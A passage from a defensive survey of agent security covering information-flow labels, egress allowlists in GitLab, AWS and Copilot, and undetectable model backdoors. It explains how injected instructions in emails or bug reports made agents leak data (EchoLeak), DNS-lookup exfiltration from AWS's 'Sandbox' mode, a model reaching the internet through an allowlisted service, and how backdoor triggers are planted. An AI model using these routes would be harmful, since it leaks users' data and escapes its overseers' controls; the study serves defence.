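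### Tasks that cannot be planned in advance

Li, Wen and colleagues found that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan as it works, so a defence can score well there by keeping the agent to its first plan. Their benchmark, AgentDyn, has 60 tasks that all require replanning. They take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo. Every task also includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a request to log in before paying, so an agent that ignores all outside instructions will fail.

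They tested ten defences and judged almost all of them insecure or too restrictive for real use. CaMeL was among the defences that most reduced the number of tasks completed. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed none of AgentDyn's tasks. This is a fair test of the design, because CaMeL deliberately gives up replanning.

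### GAAP: permission for each item and each recipient

Stanley and colleagues built GAAP (Guaranteed Accounting for Agent Privacy) to let an agent replan without leaking personal data. It drops the trust label. FIDES and CaMeL need the user's request and the planning model to be trustworthy, but GAAP treats both as possibly hostile, along with the company that runs the model.

The user keeps private details, such as a passport number, in a database and refers to them by name in requests. The model writes a plan in a small language, and GAAP's interpreter runs the plan and labels each value with the private items it may contain. Before the plan sends a value to someone, GAAP checks for a saved permission to share each of those items with that recipient, and asks the user if there is none. In Ana's case, it might ask whether Cal's bid may go to Ben.

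Permissions also cover the model. If the plan needs the model to read a result and continue, GAAP checks whether the user allows the model's provider to see that result, and every call in the next plan inherits the result's labels.

Data that an agent sends out can also come back. In one of the paper's examples, an agent checks a user in for a flight and later emails the airline's confirmation to a friend. The confirmation may include the user's passport number. GAAP logs everything it discloses, including the passport number it gave the airline, and uses that log to label whatever the airline returns. Without the log, the user would have to notice the number in the confirmation.

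GAAP also tracks when a plan branches on private data, which CaMeL's interpreter can miss. Every instruction up to the point where the branches meet again gets that data's label. A refused call returns an error that also carries the label, so an attacker cannot learn a secret by watching which calls fail.

Stanley and colleagues ran seven attacks on each of 20 tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. GAAP blocked every disclosure. Against an unprotected agent, all seven attacks worked on at least one task, and five still did when a second model judged each call. The researchers assembled these tests for their own threat model and did not include FIDES, so the results cannot be used to compare GAAP with FIDES.

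The cost was considerable:

- **Completed tasks:** GAAP did about as well as the unprotected agent on AgentDojo and 10% worse on AgentDyn. In both tests the researchers assumed that the user approved every disclosure.
- **Time:** the average task took 188 seconds, against 28 without protection.
- **Money:** running both benchmarks cost $80.78, against $28.25.
- **Interruptions:** GAAP asked the user 1.5 questions per task. Without saved permissions it would have asked 3.8.

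Saved permissions spare GAAP's users repeated questions, but they last beyond the task that prompted them. If Ana lets Ben see a bid and saves that permission, an instruction injected later can make the agent send Ben the same bid without asking her. GAAP also protects only secrecy, so a hidden instruction could still make the agent delete a file or order the wrong goods, as long as no private data went to an unapproved recipient.

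### How much label creep can design remove?

Dividing work among several agents gives each one its own context, which should stop labels from spreading. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* without running any language models. They generated random tasks, mostly with 20 tool calls, marked some calls as sensitive and passed the results between agents arranged in different ways. They counted the calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. Nothing in the simulation could lower a label.

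Labels spread least when agents could communicate directly. When four of the 20 calls were sensitive, the share of labelled calls was about five percentage points higher with a central hub than with direct links, because the hub picked up the label of everything it relayed. IsolateGPT has such a hub. Labels also spread less when there were more agents and when the same few agents had all the sensitive tools.

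Direct links multiply quickly, though, and someone has to declare and monitor each one. A workflow owner who keeps the declared topology small may therefore get more label creep. Even the best arrangement left many calls with sensitive labels, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that a system also needs a safe way to lower labels.

Another option is to estimate which inputs a model actually used. *Sightline* (2026) removed half of the unnecessary labels from an agent running the small model Qwen3-8B, with a miss rate of 3.9%. Under a FIDES-style rule, none of the 34 attack calls got through. This trade-off is good for many uses, but the guarantee depends on an estimate, and an attacker could look for text that influences the model without being detected.

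*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) criticises FIDES for failing to recover how data influences the model's reasoning. This failure matters little for security within one context, because FIDES already assumes that everything in the context influenced the answer. It matters more when the influence passes through the agent's choices or reappears in a later session.

### The labels and policies people still have to write

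Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature in May 2026. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that handles bug reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An attacker's report includes a hidden instruction to read a file of passwords and post it as a public comment. The agent is allowed to read the file, but its context then becomes private. The comment tool accepts only public data, so the framework blocks the post or asks a person to approve it.

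This works only if the developer has labelled the tool that reads the file, because this release of the framework treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. If the council's developer forgot to label the tool that reads bids, every bid would count as a trusted instruction. A declared topology fails more safely, because a forgotten connection stays closed. Microsoft has asked users whether unlabelled data should be untrusted by default, which seems better for any agent that reads outside text.

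Labels can also be too coarse. GitHub's Model Context Protocol server can mark everything in a public repository as untrusted and everything in a private one as trusted. If someone copied an attacker's document into a private repository, its hidden instructions would be labeled trusted. With email, labels are often too strict. Costa and colleagues counted only an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, so the agent would refuse to send it to others who may have received it legitimately.

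Somebody must also decide which actions are consequential and whether an email tool needs both rules or only one. For each new tool, Microsoft's open-source gateway needs a function that passes labels from inputs to results, and either a built-in policy or a new one. GAAP needs descriptions of what each service may reveal and to whom. Stanley and colleagues say these take minutes to write for each server, but they want volunteers to check them publicly, because a wrong description could let a secret through without the user being asked.

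The hardest decision is when to lower a label. Costa and colleagues suggest that a system might mark a document as trusted after a prompt-injection detector has passed it, but warn that this can weaken the guarantee. Kolluri and colleagues cite a study that bypassed a dozen such probabilistic defences. They let users endorse untrusted data but deliberately left out a button for making secret data public, because whether that is appropriate depends so much on the situation. Users must instead approve each message that would reveal secret data.

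The council will eventually want to publish the winning price, which came from a sealed bid that only Ana and the bidder may read. Joining labels never adds readers, so someone at the council has to decide that the price may be released after the deadline and that the losing bids must stay sealed.

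## Outbound connections in three products: GitLab, AWS and Microsoft 365 Copilot

Labels work only if somebody has marked the data correctly. Most products that run agents use a simpler method, an egress allowlist, which checks only where the data is going and is enforced by a proxy or gateway between the agent and the internet. GitLab, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft have all sold AI products with outbound rules of this kind, and in each case the rules left a way out that customers might not have expected.

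### What an allowlist can check

A web address such as mail.example/send has a host name (mail.example) and a path (/send). Each request also has a method, such as GET to fetch data or POST to submit it. A simple firewall can filter only by numerical network address, and large services change their addresses often. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for AI agents in healthcare, lists this as a practical difficulty of allowlists, because somebody has to keep updating the addresses or install software that tracks host names. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) recommends host name rules for the same reason. Its agents can reach a name server, a gateway and usually one outside address, the language model's.

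Rules by host name are still coarse, because one host may offer both harmless downloads and a form for posting text. Encryption normally hides the path and method from a proxy. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* (2026), which serves sandboxes for training and testing agents, opens the encrypted connection and checks every request inside it. Some of its sandboxes may therefore download software packages and models but not datasets. Its rules form an ordered list of permissions and prohibitions that ends by denying everything else. For the council's mailer, such a list could be very short:

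```
allow   POST   mail.example/send
deny    everything else
```

The proxy answers a forbidden request with an error that gives the reason, so the program fails at once instead of waiting for a reply. An audit mode logs what a new rule would block without blocking it, which is a sensible way to find out which connections a workflow needs. The proxy's drawback is that it can read everything the components send.

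### GitLab: jobs that ran without their sandbox

GitLab hosts software projects and runs automated jobs on them, such as tests. On its Duo Agent Platform, an AI agent can work on a project in a job called a flow. The agent can run commands, and it reads code and comments that outsiders may have written. An instruction hidden in that text could make the agent send source code or access keys elsewhere.

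GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* describes the protection as it stood at the start of December 2026. A program called Anthropic Sandbox Runtime (SRT) wraps the flow, intercepts each network request and compares the destination with a list of approved domains. Four destinations are always on the list, and customers cannot remove them:

- localhost, the job's own environment
- host.docker.internal, the machine on which the job's container runs
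- the customer's GitLab site
- the Duo Workflow Service, which GitLab runs to support flows

SRT also restricts file access. A flow may write to its working directory and a temporary folder, but it cannot change SRT's own settings. Reading is much less restricted, since the published settings block only SSH keys, which can be used to log in to other machines. A flow receives only the environment variables it needs, which helps protect the passwords that programs often keep there.

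An administrator can approve more domains and block others, and can decide whether individual projects may extend the list. Writing *A* for the approved domains and *D* for the blocked ones, the two modes combine the settings as follows:

Flexible mode: *A* = *A*(admin) ∪ *A*(project), *D* = *D*(admin) ∪ *D*(project)
Strict mode: *A* = *A*(admin), *D* = *D*(admin) ∪ *D*(project)

In strict mode, a project can only narrow what the administrator allowed, much as policies combine in Rajagopalan and Rao's design. In flexible mode, anyone who controls the project's configuration file can add a destination.

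One optional GitLab setting allows connections to well over a hundred more domains that programmers commonly use. GitLab leaves it off by default and warns that someone could use these domains to send data out. The list includes GitHub and Amazon's S3 storage, where anyone can open an account and receive files. Checking the domain isn't enough to tell whether data is going to the customer's account or an attacker's.

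The greater weakness was that a flow still ran when SRT did not start. SRT starts only if the job's software image includes it, the flow runs on a GitLab Runner (the program that carries out jobs), and the job has permission to create Linux namespaces, which give a process its own view of users and files. Without SRT, neither the domain list nor the file rules applied, and the agent could reach anything the runner could. The job log contained a warning, but GitLab acknowledges that "a flow can run fine and still be unprotected."

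Engineers call this failing open, meaning that the activity continues when the control on it breaks. A control that fails closed stops the activity. An electric lock on a fire exit should fail open, because trapping people is worse than letting in a thief. Controls on an agent that reads outsiders' text and can see private code should normally fail closed, because a stopped job does less harm than a leak.

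GitLab 19.6 introduced a setting called "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable". An administrator or the owner of a top-level group can turn it on for every project below them, and no project can turn it off. Customers who leave it off keep the old behaviour.

| State of the job | Setting off | Setting on |
|---|---|---|
| SRT starts normally | Runs in the sandbox | Runs in the sandbox |
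| SRT is missing or cannot start | Runs unrestricted, with a warning | Fails |
| The project supplies its own image or setup script | Depends on what the project installed | GitLab cannot guarantee isolation |

The last row is an exception because the new setting looks for a command named "srt" inside the job, and a project that builds its own image or runs its own setup script controls which program that is. The setup script is also a risk because it runs before SRT starts and, according to GitLab, can read every variable in the flow's environment, including the access token of the person who started the flow. Someone who changes the script can therefore affect what runs under a colleague's account. GitLab reads the configuration file only from a project's main branch and advises customers to require a security review of any change.

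GitLab's sandbox lacked a check from outside the job. The film prototype's sidecar proxies had the same problem. GitLab recommends a firewall on the runner's machine, or Kubernetes network rules, to limit jobs that run without SRT. Those controls would still work if a project replaced the command.

Testing the restrictions themselves would also be stronger than searching for a program's name. In *Permission Denied*, a study of coding agents, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) probed each restriction before every run to confirm that it was active, and cancelled the run if it was not.

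GitLab handles failure more safely in another part of the same platform. In GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, an agent receives no tools if the service that looks up the rules keeps failing. However, a tool without a rule defaults to "Always Allow".

### AWS: name lookups from "Sandbox" mode

AWS sells Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter, a service that runs code that agents write. Customers choose how much of the network the code can reach, and AWS originally advertised the "Sandbox" setting as "complete isolation with no external access". The security company BeyondTrust reported in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) that this was untrue, because code in Sandbox mode could still look up any domain name. Its researchers did praise the virtual machines that separate one customer's code from another's.

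A lookup can carry data even when the connection that would normally follow is blocked. To connect to mail.example, a computer first asks a name server for its numerical address. If the name server does not have the address, the query goes on to a server that the domain's owner controls. The owner therefore sees the name, so a program can send data by putting it in the name. Names can be up to 253 characters long, enough for a sentence or two per lookup. In Lampson's terms this is a legitimate channel, like the service's bill.

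The reply travels back the same way. BeyondTrust showed that an outsider could use lookups and replies to operate the interpreter remotely and copy files out of the customer's storage, while the service still reported that it had no network access. The attacker would first need to get code to run in the interpreter. That is easier with an agent than with ordinary software, because a hidden instruction in a file may influence the code the agent writes. A compromised software package could also run the attacker's code, and the interpreter includes more than 270 third-party packages.

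BeyondTrust reported the problem on September 1, 2025, and AWS reproduced it within three days. AWS deployed a fix in November, withdrew it "due to other factors", and told the researchers in December that it would change the documentation instead. AWS rated the problem's severity 7.5 out of 10. After BeyondTrust published its findings in March 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* reported that AWS said the behaviour was intended. AWS explained that Sandbox mode is for code that works with files in S3, and that the code has to look up names to find S3.

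That explanation was reasonable but incomplete, because reaching S3 requires resolving only S3's own names. AWS closed the path on April 15, 2026, a month after the publicity. According to Sonrai Security's *Global S3*, Sandbox mode now resolves S3 names and refuses others. The earlier withdrawal suggests that the narrower rule was harder to deploy than it sounds, but since the fix now works, the wider access was probably unnecessary. AWS's *Resource management* now describes the mode as providing "limited external network access".

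AWS had denied connections by default but not name lookups. A narrower control at the network's edge closed this particular path. One security executive quoted in Infosecurity Magazine therefore seems to go too far in concluding from the case that controls at the edge are fundamentally insufficient for agents.

AWS advised customers who wanted full control to use VPC mode. A virtual private cloud (VPC) is a section of AWS's network for which the customer writes the rules. The mode allows stricter isolation, but the customer has to set it up. On April 26, 2026, Gębala tested VPC mode and found that it still resolved outside names unless the customer had added a DNS firewall, which restricts the names that programs can look up (*AWS Bedrock AgentCore*).

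| Network mode | Names the code can look up | Where the code can connect |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Any | The whole internet |
| Sandbox, before April 15, 2026 | Any | Amazon S3 |
| Sandbox, afterwards | S3 names only | Amazon S3 |
| VPC | Any, unless the customer adds a DNS firewall | Wherever the customer's rules allow |

AWS's *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, an automatic compliance test, marks custom interpreters in Public or Sandbox mode as non-compliant. It checks only the mode, so an interpreter in VPC mode without a DNS firewall would presumably pass.

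The entry for S3 creates another problem because different customers share the service. S3 stores data in containers called buckets, and Sonrai Security found that code in Sandbox mode could read from and write to other organisations' buckets if the owners allowed it. An attacker could therefore exchange data with the code by allowing access to their own bucket.

Sonrai Security does not call this a vulnerability, because AWS intended the code to have access to S3 and cannot know which buckets a customer needs. Restricting access now might break legitimate work. Sonrai recommends that customers use VPC mode and write their own endpoint policy listing the buckets the code may use.

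### Permissions, and credentials that stay in the proxy

The harm a leak can do depends on what the leaking program can read. Each interpreter runs under a role, which is a set of permissions in the customer's AWS account. BeyondTrust found that the default role in AWS's starter toolkit could read every S3 bucket in the account, use every DynamoDB database table, and fetch every password or key in Secrets Manager. Other example projects had copied this role.

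AWS's rules also let the interpreter use a role created for another part of AgentCore, such as its gateway, which may legitimately need secrets. Unit 42's *Cracks in the Bedrock* separately criticised AgentCore's broad permissions, which it called "Agent God Mode".

If the council used the interpreter to add up the prices in one bid, the task would need only one file. Under the default role, a hidden instruction in that bid could have made the interpreter read every other bid in the account, along with passwords for unrelated systems. A narrow role would not have stopped data from leaving through the lookups, but it would have given the interpreter access to much less data.

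Keys and passwords should have a separate rule, because an attacker who steals one can use it from elsewhere after the workflow has ended. *Caging the Agents* reports that one group of agents had 12 keys in a plain settings file that runs whenever a command line opens. The paper's design moves the keys to a sidecar container, which adds them to outgoing requests so that the agent can use a service without holding the key.

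Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes a commercial version. Each sandbox gets a programmable proxy that runs on the same machine but outside the sandbox's virtual machine.

1. The agent sends an ordinary request with no key.
2. The proxy intercepts it and finds the rule for that host.
3. The rule identifies the sandbox that sent the request and fetches the key for that sandbox.
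4. The proxy adds the key and forwards the request.
5. The agent receives the file.

Cloudflare compares its proxy with two alternatives. Putting the key inside the sandbox is simple, but the agent may leak it. A short-lived token limits the damage from a leak, but many outside services don't accept such tokens. The proxy can use whatever kind of key the service expects, and it can add restrictions that the service doesn't offer, such as limiting each sandbox to one folder of a shared store.

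A proxy of this kind stops a misled agent from stealing the key, but the agent can still use the key for any request the rules permit. If the proxy attached AWS's broad default role to every request, the agent could read as much as before. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* describes a design that keeps the keys in tool servers behind a gateway and gives the agent no direct route to the controls of the machines it runs on. Each tool can then accept only a few specific operations, which limits the agent more tightly than giving it the use of a broad key.

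Rules can also change as a job progresses. An agent often has to download software before it starts, and Cloudflare suggests allowing that and then closing the connection. Similarly, Ryoan's modules can use the network only until somebody's data arrives. The changeover is difficult because a connection that a program opened under the loose rules could stay open after they tighten. *Avalon-M1* closes every old connection, including any still waiting for a reply, before it reports that the new policy is in force.

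### EchoLeak: an image address that carried data out

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions about their work by searching the emails and files they can read. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Copilot that it called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). An outsider could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. If Copilot later retrieved that email to answer the employee's question, its answer could include confidential data in a form that sent the data to the outsider, without the employee clicking anything.

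Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe three controls that should have prevented this.

| Control | Purpose | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-injection classifier | To detect emails that contain instructions for the model | The email read like an ordinary message to a person |
| Link filter | To remove outside links from Copilot's answers | The filter missed one way of writing a link |
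| Content security policy | To make the browser load images only from approved domains | One approved Microsoft service would fetch other addresses on request |

The content security policy was the egress allowlist here, and the browser enforced it without a gateway. The program displaying Copilot's answer loaded images automatically. To load an image, a browser has to send its address, which can contain any text, including a secret. The browser made only connections that the product allowed. It sent the request to a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list, which passed it to the outsider's server.

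A rule that permits only GET requests, like the simple example in Cloudflare's post, would not have helped, because loading an image is a GET request. Such a rule is useful because it stops an agent from changing anything on an outside service that follows the usual conventions, but a GET request still sends out an address, which can contain data.

Microsoft learned of the flaw in January 2025 and finished fixing it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft said nobody had exploited it in real attacks, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now removes embedded images and the relevant kind of link from outside content before the model reads it. Microsoft also reportedly added options to exclude outside emails from some of Copilot's work.

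These changes reduce what an outsider can put in, but a filter has to recognise each new trick. Controlling what goes out does not depend on recognising the attack, and Copilot lacked this control. A label check like the one in FIDES could have refused the answer's image address because it drew on confidential files, provided the designers treated the displayed answer as a sink. Copilot could not send emails, so its answer may have looked like text that only the employee would receive, but the browser sent part of it to the outside world.

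The same thing could happen in the council's workflow, even though the language model has no outside connection and the mailer sends the summary only to the official. If the summary contains an image address that a bidder chose, and the official's mail program loads images, the program would contact the bidder's server when the official opens the email. Sending summaries as plain text and blocking links would prevent this, much as Lampson suggested limiting the form of the bill.

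Reddy and Gujral also recommend marking outside text with tags and telling the model not to follow instructions within them. This may help, but it relies on the model to obey, and David C's advice was to put the limits outside the model. Reddy and Gujral describe prompt injection as largely theoretical before EchoLeak. Willison (2025) disagrees, having already seen similar attacks in a dozen products. He attributes them all to the combination of access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and some way to send data out. EchoLeak was new mainly because it worked without a click. Removing any one of the three parts prevents the leak, and for an assistant that must read both private files and incoming mail, the ability to send data out is the easiest to remove.

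### The reach of an approved service

In two of these products, data could pass through an approved destination to one that nobody had approved. Copilot's browser could contact a Microsoft service, which would then contact any other server. AWS's interpreter could contact S3, where an outsider could own a bucket. A component can therefore reach more places than its list of approved addresses shows.

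Let *A*(*c*) be the set of addresses on component *c*'s allowlist, and let *R*(*s*) be everything that an approved service *s* might contact for it. The component's real reach is

*R*(*c*) = *A*(*c*) ∪ *R*(*s*₁) ∪ *R*(*s*₂) ∪ …

with one term for each approved service. Suppose a sandbox may contact only a package mirror, a server that downloads software from public collections and passes it on. If the mirror can connect to the whole internet, so, in the worst case, can the sandbox. If the mirror can connect only to the three collections it serves, the sandbox's reach is four addresses. Lampson's transitivity rule follows the same reasoning. A service where strangers can store data, like S3, needs an additional rule about which account the component may use.

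The worst case depends on whether an agent can make the service do something its owner did not intend. InfoQ (2026) points out that a coding agent, unlike conventional software, can actively look for ways to do this. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) discusses OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that a model under evaluation had reached the internet through a service on its sandbox's allowlist. GitLab concludes that designers should account for everything an approved service can reach if an agent might take over that service.

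GitLab recommends limiting a package mirror's outbound connections to the collections it serves, and blocking administrative functions that ordinary downloads never use. Because the mirror's normal traffic varies little, its owner can set an alert for anything different, such as a connection that stays open or a large outbound transfer. GitLab also advises treating any internal service that an untrusted program can reach as if it were exposed to the public internet.

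GitLab's four permanent destinations include the machine hosting the container, which may run other services, and the customer's GitLab site. For customers of gitlab.com, that site also hosts projects belonging to the public, so the domain check alone would not prevent an agent from posting data there. The agent's account permissions on the site then matter more than the allowlist. GitLab limits what the agent can do by giving it an identity with restricted access and tools specific to each flow.

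Enforcing the gateway in firmware, as MICA does, would not change this, because the gateway would still pass on whatever its list allows.

### NVIDIA's guidance and what strict rules cost

*Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, published in January 2026, gives advice on coding agents from an NVIDIA team that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. It treats three controls as mandatory: blocking network access to arbitrary sites, blocking writes outside the agent's working directory, and blocking changes to the agent's own configuration files wherever they are. The third is needed because some configuration files contain commands that later run outside the sandbox, so an agent that can edit them can escape it.

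GitLab's sandbox covers the first two. A flow can still edit files in its working directory, including its own configuration, but GitLab does not use the edited configuration until it reaches the project's main branch. Review before merging is therefore an important safeguard.

NVIDIA also recommends letting sandboxes use only designated, trusted name servers. This would address the AWS problem only if those servers refused to look up names the workflow did not need, because an ordinary name server would forward such queries to the domain's owner, as AWS's did. The design in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* lets agents contact the local name server, so it also needs a rule limiting which names they can look up.

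NVIDIA argues that the operating system should enforce the rules, because an agent program can inspect a command before running it but cannot control what the command starts afterwards. For example, a permitted script might call a forbidden program. Operating system limits apply to every process in the sandbox, including those the agent program does not track.

NVIDIA's most debatable advice concerns exceptions. It says a person should approve each forbidden connection every time, and that approving once for all later uses is not enough. But it also warns that people get used to approving, as the testers in Anthropic's study did. It therefore recommends a narrow but adequate allowlist to keep requests rare, and says the organisation should block the most dangerous destinations and files in a way that no user can override. Since tired users approve most requests, these blocks probably do more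 good than the prompts.

Davidovich and colleagues measured how much such strictness hinders agents. They ran 12 combinations of a model and an agent program on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, three times under each of three policies. The first policy gave the agent full administrator (root) rights and open network access. The second removed only root access. The third also limited outbound connections to a fixed list, made most files read-only and restricted the remaining privileges.

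All 12 combinations did worse under the strictest policy and cost more to run. Success fell by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, and costs rose by between 16.0% and 167.3%. These are the results for the two with the smallest and largest rises in cost:

| Policy | GPT-5.6 Luna: success | GPT-5.6 Luna: cost of 89 tasks | Grok 4.5: success | Grok 4.5: cost of 89 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 71.9% | $13.28 | 82.0% | $46.20 |
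| No root account | 56.6% | $14.25 | 73.0% | $81.59 |
| Strictest | 53.9% | $15.41 | 74.9% | $123.49 |

For GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, most of the drop in success came from removing the root account. Adding the outbound allowlist, read-only files and other limits lowered Luna's success by a further 2.7 points and did not lower Grok's, though Grok's costs rose again. The last step added these limits together, so the allowlist's separate effect is unknown. Even so, the headline loss of 18.3 points is a poor estimate of the loss from an allowlist alone.

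Some of the loss was unavoidable because seven tasks required an action that the strictest policy forbids. The benchmark's own solutions still worked for 50 of the other 82 tasks, and the researchers wrote compliant solutions for the remaining 32. In most of the additional failures, the agent ran out of time or finished with a wrong answer, and few agents gave up early.

The agents were not told the rules in advance, so each refusal looked like an ordinary error, and they retried several times, as a person would when a download fails without explanation. *Avalon-M1*'s proxy gives the reason for a refusal, which might prevent some of these retries, but Davidovich and colleagues did not compare explained and unexplained refusals. An explanation also lets a compromised agent learn which rule stopped it, though a well-made allowlist should not depend on keeping its contents secret.

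## What isolation can and cannot show about a model nobody can inspect

Suppose the council rents a language model whose supplier keeps the weights secret. The model runs in its own Realm under a MICA policy. It can read the bids and write a summary, which reaches the official only through the council's gateway. The supplier has privately agreed with one bidder that the model will praise any bid containing a certain phrase. The bidder includes the phrase, and the official reads a summary that favours the wrong firm. The model has made no outside connections, and all the data has moved along declared ones.

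Security researchers call a hidden behaviour like this a backdoor, and the input that sets it off a trigger. The seal limits what a backdoor can do with the council's secrets, but it doesn't reveal whether the model has one.

### What attesting the weights proves

An attestation report on a model server may not identify the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes the program inside the protected area as a general-purpose loader. The loader proves its identity to a service, which gives it the key to decrypt the weights. One loader can serve many models, so its hash doesn't identify the weights it decrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also recommend that all parties be able to read the loader's source code, because it handles both the supplier's weights and the customer's data. Each party could then build the program and check that it matches the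 one running.

To identify the weights, the loader has to hash them too and include the hash in the signed report. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) does this once at start-up, then signs a statement for each answer that links the answer to the model's hash, the input and the system prompt. The council can rely on the hash because it can read the code that computed it.

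But with a closed model, the council has no copy of the weights and can't work out what the hash should be. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, points out that the report then proves only that something with this hash is running, and the customer has to trust the supplier about everything else. Still, if the council tested the model in March, a matching hash in April proves that the supplier hasn't swapped it. Signatures on an online service's answers can prove less. *AEX* (2026), one such scheme, does not aim to prove exactly which weights were used, that there were no hidden prompts, or that an answer is true.

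Imamura proposes a way for a supplier to prove facts about weights it won't disclose:

1. A testing program whose code anyone can inspect runs inside a TEE.
2. The supplier gives it the weights, and it runs a published test, such as a benchmark of resistance to prompt injection.
3. The hardware signs a report containing the hash of the weights, the test settings and the score.
4. The council later checks that the model it is using has the same hash.

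*Attestable Audits* (2025), an earlier system with a similar name, follows much the same steps, and its TEE loads weights only if their hash matches the tested model's. Imamura's prototype tested a Python script, not a language model.

A supplier could run many tests and publish only the favourable results, so Imamura advises customers to specify which tests they require. He also recommends that a neutral party host the testing machine, because a supplier with physical access might forge the reports, as Chuang and colleagues did. Even if the supplier is honest, a test reveals only the behaviour that its inputs trigger. If none of the 10,000 bids in a benchmark contains the trigger phrase, the backdoored model can score as well as a clean one.

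Evidence about execution wouldn't expose the dishonest summary either. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) distinguishes ordinary attestation, which covers the installed software, from proof of execution, which also establishes that a function ran to completion on a given input and produced a given output. The summary would pass both checks because the model did write it.

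### Backdoors that no efficient inspection can find

If the supplier let an auditor read the weights, the auditor might still miss a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some cases a dishonest trainer can hide one from every inspection whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the model.

The theorem concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. An honest training procedure produces a classifier *h* that answers +1 or −1. A dishonest one produces a classifier *h̃* and a secret key. Given any input *x*, someone with the key can compute a slightly different input *x′* for which *h̃*(*x′*) = −*h̃*(*x*). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell *h̃* from *h*. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves loans. The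 company could then charge applicants for telling them how to change the last few digits of the amount they request so that the model always approves.

Goldwasser and colleagues gave two kinds of construction. One uses digital signatures, in which a secret key produces a signature and a public key checks it. The trainer adds a checking circuit beside the classifier that treats part of each input as a message and the rest as its signature. Ordinary inputs almost never contain a valid signature, so the classifier answers as usual. When the signature is valid, the circuit determines the output instead.

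This method works with any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. Without the key, nobody can efficiently find an input on which the altered model's output differs from the original's. But someone who reads the weights might notice the checking circuit, because the method includes no step to hide it.

The other construction withstands an inspector who has all the weights and the training data, but it covers far fewer models. The main example is a network with one hidden layer:

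*h*(*x*) = sign( Σᵢ *wᵢ* cos(2π(⟨*gᵢ*, *x*⟩ + *bᵢ*)) )

The trainer draws the vectors *gᵢ* and the offsets *bᵢ* at random once, and training sets only the *wᵢ*. The dishonest trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random draw. The vectors look like ordinary random noise but have a regularity along one secret direction. Adding the key to an input changes each product ⟨*gᵢ*, *x*⟩ by almost exactly a whole number plus a half. Because cos(2π(*t* + ½)) = −cos(2π*t*), every term in the sum changes sign, and so does the answer.

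An efficient way to find the regularity would also solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard, and post-quantum encryption depends on their being hard. The researchers built a similar backdoor for another type of one-layer network. That backdoor's secrecy depends on how hard it is to find a planted cluster of connected points in a random graph.

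### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem proves that a trainer can hide a backdoor, but it is not evidence that any particular supplier has done so. Its strongest form applies to small classifiers whose first layer stays random, whereas training changes every layer of a typical language model. Goldwasser and colleagues called the result a proof of concept and left open whether the hidden regularity would survive further training. The trigger is *x′* = *x* + key, so anyone who saw an input before and after the change could find the key by subtraction and reuse it.

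In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) found that someone without the key to the lattice-based construction can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even more strongly than those made with the key. The backdoor is still hidden, but it gives its owner no special power.

Their own construction gives the owner a large advantage and works in deep networks. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses *n* input numbers into *m*, and the later layers may not stretch or shrink differences too much. Ordinary language models don't meet these conditions. The owner has a secret vector and can add it to any input with hardly any effect on the output. Leaving aside smaller factors, an inspector's chance of telling the backdoored weights from honest ones exceeds guesswork by at most about √(*m*/*n*), however much computing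 power the inspector has. Compressing a million numbers into 100 would make that limit about 1 percentage point.

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) came closer to practice by putting a backdoor in two standard types of image classifier, ResNet and Vision Transformer. Five defences failed to remove the backdoor without making the model unusable. Eggen and colleagues conjecture that nobody can detect it, but have not proved this.

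How a backdoor enters the model also matters. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can only add labelled examples to the training data. If training on those examples teaches the model the trigger rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training procedure. If the rule is too hard to learn, poisoned labels cannot install it. In tests on four language models of seven to nine billion parameters, the attacker and the defender either both succeeded or both failed.

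This is reassuring about outsiders who slip bad data into a supplier's training set, but much less so about the supplier, who can also change the weights directly or choose the random numbers. The defender also needs examples of the trigger, and the council has none.

### Looking for ordinary backdoors

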